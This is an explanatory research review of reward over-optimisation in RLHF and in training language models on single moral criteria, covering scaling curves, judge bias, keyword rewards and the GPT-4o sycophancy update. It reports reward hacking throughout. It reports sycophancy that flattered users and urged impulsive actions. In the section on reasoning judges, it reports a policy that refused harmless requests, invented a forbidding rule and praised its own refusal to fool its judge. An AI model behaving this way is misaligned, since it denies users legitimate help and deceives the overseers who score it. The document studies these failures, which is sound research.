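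Their explanation is that the training pairs cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers and leave the rest almost unconstrained. In their simplest example, a prompt has three possible answers. One comparison ranks the first above the second, another ranks them the other way round, and none includes the third. A policy that divides its probability equally between the first two answers fits these data perfectly, but so does a policy that always gives the third.

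Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d (the square root of KL divergence), which is the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact formula.

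The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest over-optimised much less, and hardly at all under one of the three methods. This probably does not contradict the earlier result on policy size, because the policy in these methods also acts as a preference model, so a larger policy may give a more accurate reward.

### How far the data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a simple model in which the gold rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy limited to K nats of KL divergence can do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K answers. The best of N draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so the gain in gold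 reward cannot exceed σ√(2K).

The number of comparisons sets a second limit on the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the others. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The lower of the two limits applies, so the best KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. Beyond that budget, the policy is choosing among answers that the data do not distinguish, and it risks over-optimisation.

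Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward they could reach closely followed the square root of log M, which accounted for 99.2% of the variation with the smallest proxy, although plain log M accounted for 99.0%. The rule also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. They tested it with best-of-n sampling and by reweighting a fixed pool of answers, but have not yet tested it on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

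The humanity experiment left open whether the helpfulness comparisons prevented evasion simply by doubling the amount of data. Under this theory, doubling the data would raise the ceiling on the gain by only a few per cent unless p is tiny, so the extra data alone is an unlikely explanation. However, the theory assumes that all the comparisons measure the same quality, and the humanity and helpfulness comparisons measured different ones.

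### Errors that do no harm

The number of errors in a reward poorly predicts how much damage they do. The proof by Shang and colleagues about wrong scores on very unlikely answers is part of a larger classification of reward errors. Some errors are harmless because the wrong score is still below the policy's average, and training usually makes below-average answers less likely. The size of the error then hardly matters, unless the answer was in fact the best one.

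Some reward errors even help. In the simplified policy that Shang and colleagues study, the push on each answer equals its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average. Suppose an excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average is −0.44, so the mediocre answer gets a push of 0.37 and the excellent one only 0.014, about 26 times less. The policy can settle on the mediocre answer and stay there for a very long time. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, the policy goes directly to the excellent one.

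A compassion judge that is unfairly harsh on bland but acceptable answers might therefore train a better policy than an accurate judge would. Shang and colleagues found a related effect when they trained a model to follow two formatting instructions at once. If the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one when it got half marks for following just one. It could learn both if it got full marks for following both and nothing otherwise.

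They also used the classification to predict which preference models would train the best policies, by excluding the probably harmless errors from the accuracy score. Across 13 preference models, the adjusted score usually predicted better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the actual improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) points to another reason why overall accuracy misleads. It finds that the result depends on how accurately the proxy ranks the best answers, because optimisation concentrates on those. A moral judge that easily separates cruel advice from kind advice may still be unreliable at choosing between two thoughtful replies, which may be the only choice it faces late in training.

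### User approval and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an over-weighted reward affected ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Lambert quotes its reply to a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet: "You're stepping into something very big."

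OpenAI combines many reward signals in training, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift. The company called this an early assessment and said that changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data may also have contributed. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

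OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward, and people who approve of flattery in ratings will probably approve of it in a trial too.

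This case is weaker evidence about over-optimisation than people sometimes assume, because OpenAI published no scores from successive stages of training. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model improved at first and then got worse. The account fits misweighting, which means giving the right considerations the wrong weights. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning will always favour whichever objective is easiest to raise. If that is right, a model trained on a single written value is more exposed than GPT-4o was, because it has no primary reward to hold that value in check.

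### What carries over to a single value

The mechanism behind the fall can operate with any score whose errors get worse as answers become unusual, whatever the score is supposed to measure. A judge's score for compassion or the good of humanity could easily have such errors. The best evidence outside ordinary RLHF comes from *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). *Rubric Dropout* trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer medical questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini judging the answers against a fixed rubric for each question. A stronger model from Anthropic supplied the gold reward on a separate set of medical questions.

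The gold reward peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers rose to 72%. In a second run, on science questions, the gold reward fell by about 22 percentage points from its peak. Yang and colleagues did not train a preference model for these runs, so a fixed judge that scores answers directly can evidently produce the same pattern. They plotted the rewards against training steps but did not fit a formula.

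Distance from the starting model also carries over, and it is the easiest part to measure because developers can calculate KL divergence for any policy without knowing what a good answer is. In the runs by Gao and colleagues without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A developer who trains on one value can therefore plot the horizontal axis of the curve exactly as in RLHF, and only the vertical axis is difficult to measure.

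Quality will probably peak and then decline when a model is trained on a single value, but this is not certain. The humanity-only run followed this pattern on at least some measures and was at its best near step 250. The evidence does not fully support Lambert's textbook, which calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF. Kwa and colleagues describe conditions under which true quality keeps rising, and Rafailov and colleagues found little or no decline in the largest model trained with one of the direct methods they tested. A short run may also end before any peak. Developers cannot use an RLHF experiment to predict where the peak will fall in their own run, because a slight change in β moves it a long way.

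### No gold reward for a contested value

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it could not measure the gap between preference labels and what people actually want. They studied the gap between a small preference model and the labels it learned from, and treated those labels as the truth. This simplification may be tolerable for general helpfulness, since users can often tell whether an answer helped them. For compassion or the good of humanity, the unmeasured gap may be larger than the one they studied.

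Researchers can use better judges as a substitute. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a criterion as met only when three leading models from different companies all agree that it is. That reduces the effect of one model's quirks, but three models that learned from similar text may share moral blind spots. The training judge and the panel also apply the same rubric, so comparing them cannot reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

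People who disagree about a value may also disagree about whether a policy is over-optimised. Suppose two groups rate the same run for compassion, and their ratings follow the reinforcement learning formula with α = 1, but with β = 0.4 for one group and 0.3 for the other. At a KL divergence of 60, the first group would consider the policy well past its peak, while the second would think it was still improving. More data would make both curves more precise but wouldn't determine which group was right.

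A model can also fool a strong judge along with the weak one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with language models as judges. An open model with 120 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and they trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Judges that gave a score without reasoning first produced the familiar result, in which the proxy reward rose to the maximum and the gold reward eventually fell. Larger judges of this type delayed the fall and raised the peak gold reward, and a KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

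With some judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold reward kept rising as well, but the most successful policy had learned to trick the gold model. The researchers read its answers and found that it refused harmless requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and then praised its own refusal. The gold model still gave these answers high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against the trick. The same policy also beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on a public creative writing test with a different judge.

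The gold reward can therefore rise without the policy improving, so people still need to read the answers. This may be especially likely with moral criteria, because a refusal that cites a rule can look like integrity.

### A judge that developers prompt instead of train

Much of the RLHF theory is about preference models that learn from comparisons. It applies fairly directly to constitutional AI, where researchers fit a preference model to a judge's choices, but less well when a judge scores each new answer directly. The rule for the best KL budget depends on the number of comparisons, so it can't be applied to direct scoring, which uses none. Gao and colleagues calculate that training a new preference model on fresh comparisons as the policy changes would raise the final gold reward. Developers who use direct scoring don't have that option and would have to change the judge or its instructions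 instead.

The usual reason for staying close to the starting model also weakens. A preference model tends to be most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, which often come from a model close to the starting policy. A prompted judge has no such link. Its errors might be as large for ordinary answers as for unusual ones, or they might depend on features, such as moral vocabulary, that a policy can adopt while staying close to the starting model. KL divergence would then be a poor warning of over-optimisation. Nobody seems to have tested this for moral judges.

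Prompted judges usually give scores with a fixed maximum, such as 9 or 10. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe caused by heavy-tailed errors. Quality can still follow the ordinary pattern of rising and then falling, which Liu and colleagues observed with scores from 0 to 9. Once most answers reach the maximum, the score also stops distinguishing good answers from excellent ones.

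### A criterion that is too narrow

In the RLHF experiments, the gold reward represents the overall quality of an answer, so a perfect proxy would remove the problem. When a model is trained on a single value, the problem would remain even if the judge measured that value perfectly, as in the example of the gambling debts.

A plot of overall quality against d could therefore show the same hump even with a perfect judge. Gao and colleagues point out that optimising a proxy that ignores relevant features can, under certain conditions, reduce true quality without limit, whatever the optimisation method. The shape of the curve thus cannot show whether the judge measured the value badly or the value was too narrow.

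Changing the judge might show whether a fall in overall quality comes from the judge's errors or from the criterion. In RLHF, larger preference models delay the fall because they make fewer errors. If a better judge of the same written value also delays it, the original judge's errors probably contributed. If the fall comes just as early, or earlier, the criterion is the more likely cause, because a more accurate judge only trains the policy more efficiently towards the narrow value.

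### Has anyone fitted the curves to a moral criterion?

Nobody appears to have fitted either formula to a policy trained on a single moral criterion. Kundu and colleagues studied the closest subject matter but did not publish the proxy reward. Yang and colleagues used the closest method, with a fixed judge and regular measurements of both rewards, but applied it to medicine and science.

The experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could use a large model's choices as the definition of compassion, train smaller preference models on those choices, and record both rewards as d increases. The fitted α and β would show how quickly a policy exploits the differences between the smaller models and the large one. They would not measure how far the large model's definition of compassion is from anyone else's, which may matter most for a contested value.

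## Rewarding a moral theory through actions, keywords and judged reasoning

The humanity principles entered training through a judge's interpretation. Some researchers have trained models more directly on a moral theory, such as utilitarianism or deontology, which holds that people have duties regardless of the consequences. They reward a model for choosing the action the theory recommends, for using the theory's vocabulary in its reasoning, or for reasoning that a judge rates highly. A model can learn to use a theory's language without making the choices the theory recommends, and these rewards differ in how well they guard against that.

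### Rewards for actions in a game

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The prompt called the options "action1" and "action2" and never named the game, so that the model could not rely on what it had read about the game. In the main experiments, the opponent played tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

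| Reward | Points for each move |
|---|---|
| Selfish | The model's own payoff |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated last time, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | The model's payoff plus the opponent's |
| Selfish and deontological | The model's own payoff, minus 3 for the same violation |

Any output other than the two action names earned −6. These formulas don't require a judge, and within the game they exactly match the researchers' definition of each theory.

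Over 1,000 training episodes, the selfish model learned to defect and the utilitarian model learned to cooperate. The deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator. It also developed a general tendency to cooperate, although defecting against a defector carried no penalty.

Tennant and colleagues then renamed the actions and tested the models on four other games, against an opponent that moved at random. The deontological rule transferred well. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly every time, whatever the payoffs. The table shows how well that strategy serves the utilitarian goal, assuming the opponent picks each action half the time.

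| Game | Total payoff: both cooperate / one defects / both defect | Average total if the model always cooperates | Average total if it always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 / 4 / 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 8 / 3 / 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4 / 5 / 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 / 0 / 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective coordination | 2 / 0 / 8 | 1 | 4 |

Only the last game can distinguish a utilitarian from a habitual cooperator, and the model kept cooperating in it. The reward was correct throughout, so this is not over-optimisation. The model never had to distinguish utilitarianism from habitual cooperation in the training game. Tennant and colleagues offer much the same explanation, and add that the model may have been unable to take the opponent's previous move into account.

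The models also learned surface features. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" after training, the models kept choosing the label they had learned, so the selfish model looked moral and the moral ones looked worse. Most changes to the order of the payoff table made little difference, but reversing both its rows and its columns made the selfish model cooperate as often as it had defected before. When the prompt described two flatmates deciding whether to clean, with no numbers, the models' choices were closer to random but still tended towards those they had been trained to make.

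Calculating a utilitarian reward of this kind requires knowing everyone's payoffs, which nobody does for most real dilemmas. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, also start from games, but they use no reward. They calculate the best strategies for a purely selfish player and for one who also asks, following Kant, what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They then train OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate those strategies.

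The training also affected the models' answers to questions about self-driving cars. Both models' answers favoured cars that save the most lives, but the selfish model's answers showed less willingness to buy such a car when its family would be the passengers, while the Kantian model's answers stayed the same whoever was inside. Imitation avoids over-optimisation because it gives the model no score to keep raising, although a model can still copy flaws in its examples, as Zhang's small model copied emojis.

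### Labels for 680 dilemmas

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) applied reinforcement learning to dilemmas written in ordinary language. They took 680 scenarios from an existing dataset. Each scenario had two actions, and human annotators had disagreed about which was better. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each scenario three times, as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a follower of virtue ethics, which asks what kind of person one should be. The action it chose under each theory became that theory's label for the scenario.

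In one scenario, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian label is to kill him, and the label for the other two theories is to refuse. "Utilitarian" here means what one language model chose when told to reason as a utilitarian. Human annotators checked the scenarios, but An and Du do not report that anyone checked the labels.

The theories disagreed on 171 scenarios. An and Du used the first 119 for training and the last 50 for testing. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on each theory for up to 150 steps. They used GRPO, the group-relative method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, with four sampled answers per prompt. The reward had two parts:

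action reward = +3 if the action matches the theory's label, −1 if it does not, −3 if the choice is unclear

keyword reward = 0.3 for each of the theory's keywords that appears in the reasoning, up to a maximum of 2

The keyword reward was meant to encourage reasoning in the theory's terms and to give the model some feedback when it rarely earned the action reward, though keywords are a surface feature of the text.

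### What the alignment score measures

These are the published alignment scores on the 50 test scenarios:

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |
| Trained on virtue ethics | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |

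The last row repeats the first because An and Du report each model's best score at any point in training, and virtue training only lowered the virtue score. They suggest that the model already leaned towards virtue ethics, so further training had little to add. The utilitarian score was highest at the final step. The deontological score peaked at step 75 and then declined, which they attribute to possible overfitting or instability. Choosing the best step using the test scenarios makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new scenarios.

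A score of 0.964 does not mean that the model chose the utilitarian action 96.4% of the time. If s is the share of scenarios in which the model picks a theory's labelled action, the score for that theory is

exp(s/τ) divided by the sum of exp(s/τ) over the three theories

The constant τ controls how strongly the formula exaggerates differences, and the paper does not give its value. If τ were 0.1, a model that matched the utilitarian label in 80% of scenarios, the deontological label in 38% and the virtue label in 42% would get the published scores of 0.964, 0.014 and 0.022. A model that matched them in 60%, 18% and 22% would get the same scores. The score measures how far one theory's match rate exceeds the others', so a model can score highly on a theory while often departing from it.

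A model could also get a high utilitarian score by always choosing the second action. Across all 680 scenarios, the second action had the utilitarian label 41.3% of the time, the virtue label 28.2% and the deontological label 25.1%. Scenarios where the theories agree add equally to all three figures, so the differences come entirely from the 171 scenarios where they disagree. On those, such a model would match the utilitarian label 64 percentage points more often than the deontological label and 52 points more often than the virtue label. With τ at 0.1, it would score 0.99, which is higher than the trained model's score.

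In the paper's examples, the second action is also the more drastic one, such as shooting an attacker or helping a parent to die. A model might therefore have learned to prefer drastic action rather than to weigh outcomes. The last 50 scenarios may have a different balance of labels. Unlike Tennant and colleagues, An and Du do not report a test with the options swapped. The deontological model does not seem to have learned to always choose the first action, because that would have put virtue ethics in second place, and utilitarianism came second.

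The test is only partly held out. Its scenarios were new to the model, but its labels came from Claude Sonnet 4, as did the training labels. If Claude Sonnet 4 makes a consistent mistake in applying utilitarianism, a model that learns the mistake will score well.

### The cap on keywords

An and Du argue that the limit of 2 on the keyword reward means that it "cannot induce superficial alignment", by which they mean reasoning that has the right keywords but leads to the wrong action. Their argument holds when one answer is compared with another:

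| Action | Total reward with no keywords | Total reward with maximum keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the label | 3 | 5 |
| Does not match | −1 | 1 |
| Unclear | −3 | −1 |

The worst matching answer beats the best non-matching one by 2 points, so no amount of vocabulary makes up for the wrong action.

But GRPO updates the model on each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If all the answers choose the same action, they all have the same action reward, and subtracting the average removes it. Writing k for an answer's keyword reward, this leaves

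advantage = (k − average k) / standard deviation of k

The table below uses four answers that contain 0, 2, 4 and 6 keywords. In the mixed group, the two answers with the fewest keywords choose the labelled action and the other two do not. Each cell gives the total reward, followed by the advantage.

| Keywords | Mixed group | All four match the label | None match the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 (matches): +0.67 | 3.0: −1.16 | −1.0: −1.16 |
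| 2 | 3.6 (matches): +1.03 | 3.6: −0.39 | −0.4: −0.39 |
| 4 | 0.2 (does not match): −1.03 | 4.2: +0.39 | 0.2: +0.39 |
| 6 | 0.8 (does not match): −0.67 | 4.8: +1.16 | 0.8: +1.16 |

In the mixed group, both matching answers become more likely, as An and Du intended. In the last column, the answer that is reinforced most combines the wrong action with the most keywords, which fits their definition of superficial alignment.

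Making keywords worth less would not help. If each were worth 0.03 points instead of 0.3, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and the advantages in the last two columns would stay the same. The cap ends the pressure to add keywords only when every answer has at least seven and so earns the maximum.

These groups become more common as training succeeds. If the model picks the labelled action with probability p, the chance that four independent answers all agree is p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴. That is 13% when p is 0.5, 41% when p is 0.8 and 66% when p is 0.9. A model that nearly always picks the labelled action would thus get most of its updates from groups in which only vocabulary matters.

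In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result. When groups are very large and the parts of the reward are uncorrelated, the correlation between the advantage and one part equals that part's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. The part that varies most therefore has the most influence, even if the developers consider another part more important.

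The division by the standard deviation is optional. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises it for weighting prompts unevenly, which Lambert also noted. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers the software An and Du built on, explains how to switch it off. Without the division, keywords would still determine which responses are reinforced when all the responses in a group choose the same action, but the updates would be smaller than in mixed groups. Lowering the value of a keyword would reduce them further.

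### Did the model learn the vocabulary?

The four-answer example follows from the published reward, but An and Du do not report that the failure occurred. Their paper has no graph of the keyword reward and no training run without it, and the alignment score measures only actions. The results therefore do not show whether the model fills its reasoning with keywords.

The utilitarian run is good evidence that keyword pressure did not stop the model's choices from changing. The other two runs are harder to interpret. If the starting model often chose the virtue-labelled action, many groups would have agreed on the action from the beginning, leaving mostly keywords to learn from. Keyword pressure might also have contributed to the deontological model's decline after step 75. But An and Du's explanations fit these results just as well.

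Rewarding keywords could even improve the model's choices. The model writes its reasoning before it decides, so an answer that discusses consequences may be more likely to end in the utilitarian action. When every answer in a group is wrong, rewarding that vocabulary might lead the model to a correct answer later, which the action reward would then reinforce. A training run without the keyword reward would show whether this happens.

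In one translation experiment, an easy surface score outweighed a more important one. Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, rewarding them with the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score. Readability varied more than accuracy within each group, so it had more influence on training. One Llama-based model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it simplified the English sentence instead, and scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o mini, which judged overall quality and played no part in training, preferred this model's translations to those of the untrained model only 36% of the time.

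Ichihara and colleagues solved this by normalising each reward separately before adding them, so that neither dominates. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, do much the same for tool use, mathematics and coding. For a keyword reward, however, this method would be harmful because it would give vocabulary as much influence as action. The advantages in the mixed group above would become −0.30, +0.48, −0.48 and +0.30, so the matching answer with no keywords would become less likely and the non-matching answer with six would become more likely.

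*GDPO* also discusses giving the easier reward only when the answer meets a threshold on the harder one. Under that rule, a model would get no reward for keywords unless it chose the labelled action. Four wrong answers would all get −1, so training would not make any of them more or less likely. Four right answers could still get different rewards for their keywords, which would leave the action correct but make the reasoning a poor guide to how the model reached it.

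### Judged reasoning

A judge can give a low mark to an answer that mentions "the greatest good" but never considers who would be affected, whereas a keyword counter can only detect the phrase. *MoReBench*, a test of moral reasoning, has more than 23,000 criteria for this kind of assessment, such as whether an answer identifies the moral considerations, weighs the trade-offs and gives a usable recommendation. It includes 150 examples that test reasoning under five moral theories. An and Du suggest replacing their keyword reward with a more expressive one, such as a learned evaluator.

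GRPO calculates advantages the same way whether keywords or a judge are used to score the reasoning. If four answers recommend the same action, any reward for the action cancels out, and the judge's marks for reasoning determine which answers become more likely. The same is true if the model compares its own answers in a tournament. Suppose the judge gives the four answers 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1. After division by the standard deviation, the last answer has an advantage of +1.5 and the others −0.5, the same as if the last answer had scored 10. If the extra 0.1 came from a phrase the judge scores highly, training reinforces that phrase.

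*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) suggests that when a judge gives a small model nearly constant scores, training may reward moral language without changing what the model does.

It can be reasonable to reward reasoning even when answers agree on the action. Two people can refuse to lie for a friend, one out of respect for the person who would be deceived and the other for fear of being caught, and a moral theory may well distinguish between them. If the judge recognises such differences, which developers would need to check against human judgements, the model can still learn something useful after its choices of action have settled. But scoring based on vocabulary does the most damage at this stage, because differences in action no longer outweigh the effect of word choice on the reward.

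## How training finds the style a moral judge prefers

A judge's scores for moral reasoning depend on style as well as substance. In the formula from Wang and colleagues, the reward is the sum of quality, bias and noise. The policy receives only this total, so phrasing that the judge overrates raises the reward just as a better argument does. Whether training reinforces the phrasing or the argument depends largely on how the policy's own answers differ from one another.

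### Training follows the differences between answers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result about the ideal policy under the objective with the KL penalty. When training is light, the share of answers with a given feature changes by roughly

p(1 − p) × gap / β

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that have the feature, the gap is how much higher those answers score, on average, than the rest, and β is the weight of the KL penalty.

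Suppose answers containing the word "must" score 0.4 higher on average, and β is 1. If half of the starting model's answers contain the word, training raises that share by about 10 percentage points. If only 2% contain it, the share rises by less than 1 point. If all or none of them contain it, the share stays the same, however large the score difference.

Random noise averages out, so the gap is the sum of a difference in quality and a difference in bias. If the sampled answers all give equally sound advice and differ only in tone, training favours some over others only because of the judge's bias about tone.

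Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the reward gives nearly the same score to all the answers a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. A less accurate reward whose scores differ more can improve true quality faster. If a moral judge's scores vary more with style than with substance, the model will probably learn style first, as with keyword rewards.

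### Which biases training finds first

Wang and colleagues tested this by giving a judge known biases. They took an ordinary judge's score and added 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions, with one bias per run. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

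| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that, in the first 60 steps, answers that succeeded at the real task had the feature more often than answers that failed. Within each task, exploitation began sooner when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real task reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it, which makes it common enough for the policy to discover the bonus. The evidence from six runs is only suggestive, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

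How fast a feature spread afterwards seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce it. When told to, the model always used the particular words, but it produced the fixed layout correctly only 66% of the time. The layout also spread most slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus.

### A tournament of moral arguments

Firm moral language is easy to write and often appears in good arguments, so it is a likely candidate to spread this way. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, observed this spread in an experiment at Google DeepMind. Their stated criterion was the quality of a moral argument, and they expected that a model that learned to argue well would also judge well.

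The dilemmas had to have no easy compromise, because a policy might otherwise earn reward by proposing one. A model with 31 billion parameters extracted 185 candidates from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and translated each into logic as a premise and two duties. A logic solver then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 passed.

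The solver catches some subtle mistakes. For example, it would reject the sample translation in the extraction prompt, about a man who steals bread for a starving child. The premise already includes the theft, so nothing the man does could fulfil the duty not to steal. But the solver checks only the logical translation, and it cannot represent one duty outweighing the other, though many dilemmas depend on which duty is stronger.

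The researchers paired each dilemma with five moral theories: Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. This gave 780 prompts, each a request for a recommendation argued strictly from one theory. The policy was a small version of Google's Gemma 4, with 4.5 billion effective parameters. It generated eight answers to each prompt and then judged them itself.

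The judge compared all 28 pairs of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, making 56 judgments per prompt. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Its instructions listed 15 dimensions of argument quality, grouped under logic, rhetoric and dialectic. Dialectic covers whether an argument helps resolve the issue and answers likely objections. The judge gave a verdict on each group and one on overall quality, but only the overall verdict affected the reward.

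A statistical model converted the verdicts into a strength s for each answer, using the rule

probability that answer i beats answer j = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + ν exp(sⱼ))

The constant ν is greater than 1 and leaves room for ties. If ν were 2, two equally strong answers would each win a third of the time and tie the other third. The reward and the advantage were

rᵢ = sᵢ − 0.30 × (lengthᵢ − average length) / standard deviation of length

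Aᵢ = rᵢ − average reward of the other seven answers

The second term of the reward penalises length to offset a common bias among judges towards longer answers. The advantage is calculated as in RLOO, a version of group-relative training. RLOO doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, so it avoids one cause of the trouble with keyword rewards. A tournament can still magnify small differences, because an answer that is slightly better than all seven rivals wins every comparison and the verdicts don't record the margin.

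The policy reasoned privately before each visible answer, and the researchers applied the reward's updates only to the answer. They used this method, called masked thinking, because rewards can otherwise influence the reasoning, which people may later want to monitor.

They also compared the judge with people before relying on it, using 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, and it was reasonable by the usual standards. When the judge chose the same argument in both orders, it agreed with human ratings 78.5% of the time. A judge with 31 billion parameters was only slightly better, at 80.4%. Agreement rose to 93.3% where people had a strong preference and fell to 55.0%, near chance, where they had little or none.

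### The style the policy learned

Training went through the prompts twice, in 48 steps, so the researchers could compare the policy's earlier and later answers to the same dilemma. They measured 101 features of layout, grammar and wording.

The later answers used "must" and "should" more often, by about one standard deviation. Longer answers accounted for much of this increase, but 0.26 standard deviations remained after adjusting for length. The later answers also used "because" and concessions such as "though" and "even if" less often, and "thus" more often. Sentences grew shorter and simpler, and bullet points and bold type replaced headings and numbered lists. In one dilemma about a state execution, an early answer explained that a person has dignity "because" people are rational agents. A later answer began its resolution with "we must move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus".

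The researchers then estimated how strongly the reward favoured each feature by checking whether answers with more of it had higher advantages than other answers in the same group. This comes close to directly measuring the gap in Shapira and colleagues' formula. Across the features, the correlation between how strongly the reward favoured a feature and how much its use changed was 0.61. The reward favoured "must" and "should" most. But some features, such as bullet points, spread even though the reward slightly disfavoured them.

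These figures alone cannot show that the judge preferred firm wording itself, because the answers that used it may also have been better argued. Experiments that change only the wording test this more directly. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models rate job candidates' answers that had the same technical content but were written either confidently or with hedges. One Llama model credited 7 of 11 confident answers with at least a basic understanding, and none of the hedged ones with a clear understanding. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that five strong preference models were still biased towards overconfidence.

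But judges do not always favour forceful language. In one test in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), adding words of certainty to the wrong answer made judges choose the correct one more often. A developer therefore cannot assume that training against any judge will lead a policy to write "must".

### A coherent register or a set of tricks

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues argue that the policy learned a single register, meaning a way of writing suited to a purpose (here, giving verdicts), rather than a set of unrelated tricks. Their main reason is that 86% of the features moved in the same direction under all five theories that the prompts assigned. The theory affected the size of a change far more than its direction.

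Kantian terms became less common even in answers to Kantian prompts, falling from 21.9 to 18.9 per 1,000 words. So the policy also did not simply adopt a theory's vocabulary, as a model might if it were rewarded for using keywords. Words such as "can" and "might" became more common overall, which the researchers take as a sign that the answers were decisive without being dogmatic. However, these words became rarer under Kantian prompts.

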